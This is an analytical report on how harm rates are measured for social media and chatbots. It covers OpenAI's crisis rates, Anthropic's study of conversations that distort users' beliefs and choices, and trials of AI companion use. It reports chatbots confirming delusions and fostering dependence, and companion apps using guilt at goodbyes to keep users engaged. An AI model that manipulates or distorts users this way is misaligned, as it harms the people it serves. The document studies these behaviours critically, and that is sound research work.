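Scientific American describes a rival commentary in the same journal that calls misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Low average exposure can't settle the dispute over how serious the threat is, because a few people who act on a false belief can injure others who never saw it. The exposure estimates also have errors. Many studies classify whole websites as untrustworthy, which counts their accurate articles as misinformation, while studies that rely on fact-checkers miss whatever the fact-checkers didn't check. Most of the data come from the United States and Western Europe, and Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, partly because platforms spend less on moderation there.

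The review deliberately leaves out mental health, and its findings may not apply to bullying, because teenagers don't seek out harassment the way viewers of extremist channels often seek out those channels. Instagram's weekly figure of 51% suggests that bad experiences are widespread, but it doesn't show whether the same half of users have them every week or different users do each week. The two cases would call for different responses.

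### Content rates and self-reports

Meta has a reasonable case for continuing to measure content, because it can remove a post, show it to fewer people or find it sooner, and then use prevalence to check whether those efforts worked. Between late 2025 reports, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributes to adjustments in its detection technology. A survey of users' feelings would be a poor test of that change, because a teenager may feel worse for unrelated reasons, such as a bad week at school.

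However, changes in labelling also moved the figures, as they had in 2024. In the same period, nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for increases in several categories. An outside auditor can check whether the company followed its method, as Ernst & Young did in 2022, but a clean audit would not show that the rules cover what harms people.

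Self-reports have other weaknesses. People forget, or place an older event within the past seven days, and each respondent decides what counts as bullying. Those who were hurt most may have left the platform, or may be more eager than others to answer. The revision of the estimate for unwanted advances from 24.4% to 13% shows how much a result can depend on the analysis. People are also poor judges of how common something is. In a survey that Budak and colleagues cite, Americans estimated that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, whereas untrustworthy sites made up only 5.9% of visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Questions about a specific event in a person's own week, such as "did you receive any unwanted sexual advances?", probably suffer less from this problem than questions about what social media is like in general.

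The two methods therefore measure different things, and a platform could combine them by asking a random sample of users about bad experiences in the past week and then examining, with permission, what those users had seen. That would show which bad experiences came from content that broke the rules, which came from content the rules allow, and whether the same people had them repeatedly.

### What carries over to chatbots

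Counting views makes sense on social media mainly because one post can reach a million people, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the share of replies that are harmful, and the same arithmetic applies. If one reply in 2,000 is harmful, a person who receives 500 replies a day gets a harmful one every four days on average, and a person who receives five a day gets about one a year.

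Content measures are easier to defend for chatbots than for social media. A social media company moderates what other people write, while a chatbot company can retrain the system that wrote the reply, so the rate of bad responses measures something the company controls almost entirely.

A single chatbot reply may be even harder to judge than a social media post, because the risk can depend on what the user disclosed in earlier conversations, as with ChatGPT's health advice. Bystanders also can't report a harmful reply, since usually only the user and the company can see a private conversation. On social media, other users can see a cruel comment and researchers can collect public posts.

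Companies could ask chatbot users about their experiences, as Instagram did. Bejar found that the best way to measure a support tool was to ask people whether they got the help they needed. This would work for someone who wanted a crisis line and didn't get one, but not for someone a chatbot has persuaded of a delusion, who may be delighted with the conversation. For such harms, researchers need evidence from relatives, clinicians or the conversations themselves.

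## What do the published rates for chatbots count?

OpenAI and Anthropic have searched users' conversations for signs of harm and published the results. OpenAI's October 2025 rates are shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis in a given week. Anthropic's January 2026 rates are shares of conversations with Claude that could distort what a user believes, values or does. Most of these rates are well below 1%. At that level, a small error in detection can hide a large change in the number of people affected.

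### OpenAI's three weekly rates

OpenAI published separate rates for suicidal planning or intent, psychosis or mania, and emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these rates to 800 million weekly users to get the numbers of people in the table.

| Possible signs of | Users per week | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
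| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two suicide rates have different definitions. The user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the three user rates would count them more than once. The share of users who show signs of at least one problem is between 0.15% and 0.37%, or 1.2 million to 3 million people.

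Where the definitions match, the user and message rates together give a rough measure of how many such messages each affected user sends. For attachment, the message rate (0.03%) is a fifth of the user rate (0.15%). If ChatGPT users send 50 messages a week on average, users in this group send an average of about ten that show attachment. If the message rate doubled while the user rate stayed the same, that average would rise to about twenty, but the user rate alone would not show the change. OpenAI would need to publish more decimal places for this measure to work well, because a rounded 0.01% can mean anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

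OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define what counts as a case, and asked outside clinicians to review them. Each guide describes the features of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. The mental health guide includes milder signs such as isolated delusions, but the published rate covers only psychosis and mania. Depression has no rate of its own because OpenAI considered its most acute cases already addressed by the work on suicide. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from patterns such as an exclusive attachment that damages the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. This distinction is hard to draw from text alone, because someone who writes that they prefer ChatGPT to people may still be seeing their friends.

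Clinicians who rated more than 1,800 of the chatbots' replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, so 71% would be barely better than chance. OpenAI reported agreement only for the replies. Its announcement does not include how often clinicians agree on which users are in crisis, though the prevalence rates depend on that judgment.

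### A 65% to 80% fall in bad responses

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health, 65% in those about suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It compared the updated model with the 15 August version. OpenAI deployed the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The announcement does not give the rate of undesired responses in real conversations before the update. A 65% fall could take the rate from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news article about the update, concludes that more than 20% of responses still fall short, which would follow only if every response had fallen short in August.

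The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In an automated test on more than 1,000 deliberately hard mental health conversations, the share of failing responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. When clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired responses. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported over 25% fewer undesired responses from the August model than from GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Combined with the later 65% reduction, that would suggest about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, almost twice the reduction the clinicians found. These results can all be correct because they come from different sets of conversations, but they can't be combined into a trend.

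The user rates could stay the same even if ChatGPT gave fewer bad responses, because many people in crisis were probably in crisis before they opened it.

### Anthropic's rates per conversation

*Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic study of disempowerment potential, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It distinguished three ways in which a conversation could disempower a user:

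- **Reality distortion:** Claude could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, for example by sending a partner the messages it writes.

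An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each form from "none" to "severe", after a smaller model had removed conversations with no relevance, such as most requests for coding help. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its own summary:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
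| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The choice of threshold changes which problem looks most common. At the severe level, reality distortion is the most common and action distortion the least, but at the moderate level the order is reversed. A company that published only the severe rates would draw attention to delusions and away from the much larger number of people who let Claude run parts of their lives.

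The severe rates are also sensitive to errors in rating severity. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a "severe" rating meets that standard even if the human chose "moderate". Moderate action distortion is about 53 times as common as severe action distortion, so wrongly rating just 2% of the moderate cases as severe would be enough to produce the published severe rate.

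The researchers also measured conditions that make disempowerment more likely. Vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis, was the most common, and was severe in about one conversation in 300. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about one in 1,200. The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 5% in those about health or about society and culture.

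The researchers distinguished actual harm from potential harm by looking for signs that users had acted on what Claude wrote or come to believe it. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. For example, some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could detect such harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

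### One person, many conversations

Anthropic's rates count conversations, so they do not show how many people are affected. The rate for severe reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. These might come from 1,140 people with one conversation each, or from 100 people with eleven or twelve each. The rate would be the same in both cases, though the second would be more worrying for the individuals.

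Rating each conversation separately can also make a severe problem look mild. A severe rating for action distortion requires a user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life. Someone who asks Claude to make forty decisions in one long conversation might meet that standard, while someone who relies on Claude just as much but opens a new conversation for each decision might receive forty mild ratings. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that it examined conversations in isolation, and Anthropic suggests studying users across all their conversations instead.

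OpenAI has since shown that a company can connect some of this information. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. In tests where signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread over several conversations, OpenAI's changes improved the rate of safe responses by 39%. The notes could also help measure how often a person returns in crisis. But they could make a future prevalence rate higher than the 2025 one simply because the detector picks up signs it used to miss.

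### Why did Anthropic's rates rise?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Disempowerment potential rose most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, so the new models cannot fully explain it.

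Signs of vulnerability also increased substantially. The researchers doubt that people in general became so much more vulnerable in a year. They think users may have grown more willing to disclose their problems, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings.

A drop in complaints about plain mistakes could also, by itself, considerably raise the rate of disempowerment potential. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 (5%) have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, users rate only 800 conversations, and the same 50 make up 6.25%, an increase of a quarter.

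User ratings are a poor guide to harm. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that tracked only user ratings could therefore mistake a rise in false beliefs for an improvement.

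### How false alarms hide a rise

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves alone. When a condition is rare, even a detector with excellent specificity can produce more false alarms than there are true cases. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the true cases.

Suppose 0.1% of users are in crisis, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The table shows what happens among a million users when the number in crisis rises by half.

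| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Users in crisis whom the detector flags | 900 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| All flagged users | 1,899 | 2,349 |
| Flagged rate | 0.190% | 0.235% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 57% |

At first the flagged rate is almost twice the true rate, and fewer than half of the flags are correct. The number of people in crisis then rises by 50%, but the flagged rate rises by only 24% because false alarms stay the same. If the company also improved the detector's specificity to 99.95%, false alarms would fall by half and the flagged rate would be 0.185%, slightly lower than at first despite the 50% increase in crises.

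OpenAI's announcement does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its detector. The lowest rate it reports is 0.07% of users, for psychosis or mania. If that figure is an uncorrected count of flagged users, the specificity must be at least about 99.93%, since a detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users. Even with a specificity of 99.93% or higher, anywhere from almost none to all of the flags could be correct.

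False alarms may also be more common among heavy users. Suppose a detector checks each message separately and wrongly flags one in 100,000. A healthy person who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm that week, compared with 0.5% for someone who sends 500. If everyone used the chatbot more, the share of flagged users would rise even if nobody's mental health changed. Analysts who compare heavy and light users need to allow for this before concluding that heavy users are more distressed.

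Outside tests of sensitivity are scarce. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations led to an alert. These results are a reason to worry about missed cases, but OpenAI may well require stronger evidence to alert a parent than to count a user in a statistic.

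### Correcting the rate

If analysts know how often a detector errs, they can estimate the true prevalence. The standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, is:

True prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for missed cases. For the first column of the table, the formula gives (0.0019 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%. For the second column it gives 0.15%, so the correction recovers the full 50% rise.

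The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flagged rate of 0.19%, an analyst who assumed a specificity of 99.95% would estimate a true prevalence of 0.16%. At 99.85% the estimate would be 0.04%, and at 99.8% it would be below zero. To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.05 percentage points, clinicians would have to review a random sample of about 15,000 users who are not in crisis.

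Sensitivity takes even more work to check. In the example, the detector misses 100 people among the roughly 998,000 it does not flag, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 unflagged users to find ten of them. They can read fewer by sampling more heavily from users with weaker warning signs, as the Swedish gambling surveys did with people at high risk, as long as they weight the results afterwards.

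The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. A detector may miss more cases in languages it handles badly, or when teenagers adopt new slang for self-harm, so analysts should check it again in each period and for each large group of users. The formula corrects only the total, so a company cannot use it to identify which of the flagged people need help.

### Is any published rate flat?

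No published series of chatbot harm rates is long enough to show that rates are flat. OpenAI's three user rates come from a single measurement, as do Anthropic's rates for ordinary conversations. The only published trend is an upward one in Anthropic's year of rated conversations.

Platformer hoped in 2025 that OpenAI would publish updated rates within six months or a year. OpenAI does not appear to have done so. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and new methods for testing the models. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a test of how well models respond in realistic conversations. Neither gives a new estimate of how many users are in distress.

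The independent research group Transluce also tested responses, using over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In the results, published in August 2026, newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to creative writing and role-play about suicide. Because the users were simulated, the results don't measure how common such crises are.

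In October 2026, OpenAI published figures showing that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). 凤凰网 adds that almost half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. These figures measure intensity, so they are a useful addition to prevalence, but the average doesn't show how unevenly use is distributed. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours on ChatGPT on a typical day, they would account for 3.6 minutes of a 15-minute average, or about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on it. Neither report specifies whether the 2% refers to a day, a week or a longer period, so we can't tell whether they do.

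Companies could produce a usable series of rates without keeping people's conversations for years. They could run the same version of a detector on a new random sample every month and store only the counts. Samples can easily be large enough. With another 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 12% in the rate of severe reality distortion, assuming the conversations were independent. OpenAI would also need to report established users separately, so that new users do not dilute the rate.

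### Are chatbot users more distressed than other people?

OpenAI's rates look low compared with surveys of the general population. Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 and that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. The 12.6% figure is 84 times OpenAI's rate of 0.15%.

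Much of this gap comes from the different periods. If each of those young adults had suicidal thoughts in only one week of the year, an average of 0.24% would have them in any given week. If they all had such thoughts every week, the weekly figure would be 12.6%. The true figure must lie between these two, but nobody can tell where without knowing how long the thoughts last.

The populations and definitions differ too. The survey figure covers young Americans, while ChatGPT has users of many ages all over the world. The survey also counts serious thoughts of suicide, which are more common than the explicit planning or intent that OpenAI counts. The figure for mental illness is even less comparable, because it includes many conditions that OpenAI does not count.

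Disclosure is probably the largest difference. A survey asks everyone directly, but a chatbot company learns about a crisis only if the user writes about it. Suppose 2% of users are planning or intending suicide in a given week, and 7.5% of them tell ChatGPT. OpenAI would find signs in 0.15% of users. It would find the same rate if only 0.3% were in that state and half of them told ChatGPT.

OpenAI's rates therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less distressed than other people. Researchers could find out by asking a random sample of adults the same questions about the past week and comparing chatbot users with non-users of the same age and country. With permission, they could also check what share of the users in crisis had mentioned it to the chatbot, which is the missing disclosure rate. A difference between the groups would not prove that chatbots cause distress. Studies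 that follow the same people over time, or randomly assign them to different kinds of chatbot use, as OpenAI and MIT have done for loneliness, are better suited to that question.

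## Is harm from AI companions concentrated among heavy users?

Researchers have found more signs of emotional dependence among the people who use chatbots most. But most of the harm can still fall on lighter users, because there are many more of them. Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users. In a year, 10% of the 1,000 heaviest users withdraw seriously from friends and family, compared with 0.5% of the other 99,000. That makes 100 cases among the heavy users and 495 among everyone else. Heavy users are 20 times as likely to withdraw but account for only 17% of the cases.

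Nobody appears to have published the number or severity of cases of harm among the top 1% of companion users. Existing studies address narrower questions about who uses AI for company, who becomes attached to it, and whether using it more makes people worse off.

### How many people use AI for company?

In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% of them had an AI companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a single survey can't show which came first.

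Most of these companion users also had a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had at least one. Even if the remaining 7% all had AI companions, 26% of respondents would have both a companion and a strong friendship. That is nearly four in five of the 33% who had companions.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also found 33%, but theirs is the share of 2,028 British adults who had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so about one in eight past-year users was a daily user.

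People who use AI often, for any purpose, are more likely to use it for companionship. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 66% of daily AI users use it this way, compared with 49% of those who use AI a few times a week. Heavy users of a general chatbot therefore include many people who use it as a companion and many who don't.

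### Emotional conversations among ChatGPT's heaviest users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of voice users. Users counted as heavy if they ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on any day of the study. AI classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as users seeking support, expressing affection or being called by a pet name.

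Every sign was more common in the heavy group, and some were more than twice as common. Heavy users differed even more from one another than from the other group. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Each sign appeared regularly only among the tenth of users who showed it most, and a small number of people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

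Heavy use is therefore a poor stand-in for emotional use, since someone may talk to ChatGPT for hours to practise Spanish. A company that looked for emotionally attached users by hours alone would mostly find people who rarely have emotional conversations. OpenAI's later rate of 0.15% for heightened attachment avoids this problem because it is based on what people write.

Phang and colleagues also followed individual heavy users over three months. Emotional signs changed little or declined in most of them but became more frequent in a small group. An average across all heavy users could easily miss that group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in people's lives, such as a bereavement, had caused the increase.

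In a separate survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were only slightly more likely than the comparison group to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Answering was voluntary, so the survey may have included too few or too many of the most attached users.

### A four-week trial with no light-use group

OpenAI and MIT also ran a randomised trial, which 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal topics, practical topics or a free choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

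*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effects of these assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time using ChatGPT, those in the highest tenths socialised significantly less by the end and had become significantly more dependent.

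The second result is much weaker evidence of cause than the first, because the researchers did not assign how much participants used ChatGPT. A participant who lost a job in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen friends less for that reason alone. Each tenth of the participants contained only about 98 people. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, so few used it as much as a devoted user of an AI companion would.

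The trial also did not include a group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end than at the start, but both changes might have happened anyway.

Phang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This comparison loses part of the benefit of random assignment, because the type of chatbot may affect how long people talk. Among the top tenth of users by time spent, the most common condition was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. The group is small, but this is some evidence that a chatbot's design can turn people into heavy users.

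### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting, the urge to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other, as when a smoker still craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

To test whether this happens with AI, the researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered a survey a month later.

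The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was, on a scale from 0 to 100. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad participants felt each week when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose in every group over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

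Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. This percentage is hard to interpret alone, because a quarter of people would show the pattern if liking and wanting each went up or down at random.

The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotions rather than politics, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

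Despite these signs of attachment, relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after a month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) either way. Social health improved by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. People who discussed emotions had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but did no worse than those who had only one conversation.

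A narrow margin around zero rules out a large average effect, but not serious harm to a few people. If 3% of participants had got worse by one standard deviation and no one else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.03 standard deviations. The trial also varied how warm the AI was, while keeping everyone's use light. Even a participant who spent ten minutes on each of the 21 sessions would have used it for just three and a half hours in a month. The results show that a warm chatbot can create attachment in ordinary adults, but they contain almost no information about people who use one for three hours a night.

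### What surveys of Character.AI users add

The main evidence on heavier use comes from Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app. The 11.8% who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than the others, and the gap was wider among those who used it more intensely.

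The study's estimates do not show that heavy companionship users were worse off than light ones. The table adds up these estimates to give each group's predicted well-being relative to someone who uses the app with average intensity and mainly for something else, such as entertainment.

| Main purpose | Low intensity (one unit below average) | Average intensity | High intensity (one unit above average) |
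|---|---|---|---|
| Something else | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |

Companionship users had almost the same well-being at every level of intensity. The gap between them and other users grew with intensity because, among the other users, the more intense ones had higher well-being. The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, and found this widening only when they asked people for their main purpose. It did not appear when they classified people's descriptions of their chatbot relationships, and it was not significant in the chat histories that 237 people donated.

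A follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who initially used the app intensely tended to remain intense users, and they later used it more for companionship. After accounting for later use and earlier well-being, the study found no significant direct association between initial intensity and well-being a year later.

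The study did find small indirect associations. Intense use at the start predicted intense use later, which was associated with lower well-being. Through this path, one standard deviation more intensity at the start was associated with a fall of 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being. For a typical person, that would be a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

Time with other people may explain part of the link. Users who reported more intense chatbot use at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This route accounted for a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. But the researchers measured all three in the same survey. Someone who became depressed might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same result.

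### Does heavy use make people worse off?

Lonely people may simply use companions more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. In the 2025 Character.AI survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of a study removes part of this problem, but it can't account for events during the study, such as a divorce.

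People who drop out of a study can also distort its results. Zhang and colleagues lost 62.9% of their original participants, mostly because those people had left the website used for recruitment. They estimated that the odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being. The heaviest users were therefore the most likely to drop out.

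The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. The follow-up overstates the harm if the missing heavy users were mainly thriving, and understates it if they included people in crisis. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but acknowledge that this can't remove bias from causes they did not observe.

Some people may also benefit. In Elon University's survey, 59% of companion users agreed that AI gives them the support they need, and 51% agreed that talking to it helps when they are stressed or upset. These answers show that people value the conversations, but not whether they would have been worse off without them. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood right after a conversation but did not improve their health over the month.

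Because such benefits could offset serious harm to a few people in an average, studies should also report how many people got much worse.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and those who most wanted company may respond differently. In the Replika group, people with a stronger desire for connection tended to see the chatbot as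 more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their social lives.

### What happens when people stop?

An experiment can also take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service web addresses and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

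Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state did not differ significantly between the groups.

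The study by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence of cause than any of the comparisons between heavy and light users, and it does not support the idea that harm rises with daily hours. The reduction in loneliness was no larger among people who used AI for more time each day, but it was larger among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because AI was a more settled part of their routines.

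The result may not apply to companion users, though. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users would probably have refused to do. In addition, 26% of the one-day group but only 14% of the two-week group failed to complete the final survey, although adjusting for this gave similar results.

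### A trial among the top 1%

To find out whether heavy companion use causes harm, researchers could run a similar experiment on the heaviest users. On a companion app with 2 million weekly users, the top 1% by hours over the past month would be 20,000 people. Researchers could invite the adults among them and randomly assign those who agree to one of three groups. The first would keep using the app as usual, the second would receive prompts to take a break, and the third would have a limit that gradually halves their usual time.

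A comparison group that carries on as usual is essential because people who enter the top 1% during an exceptional month will often use the app less the next month anyway. Without that group, researchers would attribute the drop to the limit.

The researchers should run the same trial on a random sample of ordinary users. If halving use helps heavy users more, the researchers can check whether this is only because heavy users give up more hours. Suppose cutting two hours a day reduces loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations among heavy users, and cutting 15 minutes a day reduces it by 0.025 among ordinary users. The effect per hour would be 0.10 in both groups, so heavy users would be suffering more harm only because they use the app more.

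Such a trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, a simple comparison of two groups requires:

n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.10² = 1,570 people in each group

To detect a difference of 0.10 between the effect on heavy users and the effect on ordinary users, the trial would need 3,140 people in each of the four groups. Rare, severe outcomes require even more people per group. If 1% of heavy users had a crisis in a given month and a limit cut this to 0.5%, the trial would need about 4,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A small university team could not recruit that many of an app's heaviest users, but the company that runs the app could.

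The analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the prompts or got around the limit. Comparing those who cut down with those who didn't would bring back the original problem, because people who manage to cut down may be less troubled to begin with. The app's logs would show how much participants used it even if they stopped answering surveys. The researchers would also have to ask participants about other apps, since a person who reaches the limit on one companion can open another.

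Taking a companion away from someone who relies on it carries some risk. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose most as the end of access approached. A responsible trial would therefore reduce use gradually, let people leave at any time and have clinicians follow those who get worse. Testing reminders to take a break would be a gentler first step. OpenAI already shows these to teenagers and could randomly vary when they appear.

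### Hours, nights, lost company or money?

The studies so far define heavy use differently. The ChatGPT platform study counted voice messages, while the OpenAI and MIT trial measured minutes. The Character.AI surveys used a seven-item scale in which only one item measured time. Others covered whether people were proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Because the scale combines amount of use with attachment, its scores can't show whether long hours lead to attachment.

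Hours of use are the easiest measure to log and compare. Phang and colleagues preferred time to message counts because people exchange messages at different rates in voice and text. Surveys record hours less well. The top answer in the Character.AI surveys was "more than 3 hours per day", which groups the heaviest users with everyone else above 3 hours. The top spending answers in the British gambling survey had the same problem.

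Hours of use also partly reflect the app's design. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as guilt. These tactics significantly increased engagement. An increase in hours may therefore reflect a change in the app rather than in its users' needs.

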